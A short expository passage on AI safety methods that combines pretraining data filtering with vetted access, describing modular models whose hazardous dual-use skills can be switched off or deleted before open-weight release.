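Developers can combine the two approaches. Li and colleagues suggested giving ordinary users a model without the hazardous knowledge and approved users the original. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that developers can produce both versions from a single training run by confining a dual-use skill to a small part of the model. GRAM has four modules that a developer can switch on or off independently, so it could provide 16 versions of one model.

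Vetted access can't protect a model whose weights anyone can download, so open models have to be released without the skill. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the relevant module before release, but warn that there may be no method that can cleanly separate wanted and unwanted capabilities when they overlap substantially.
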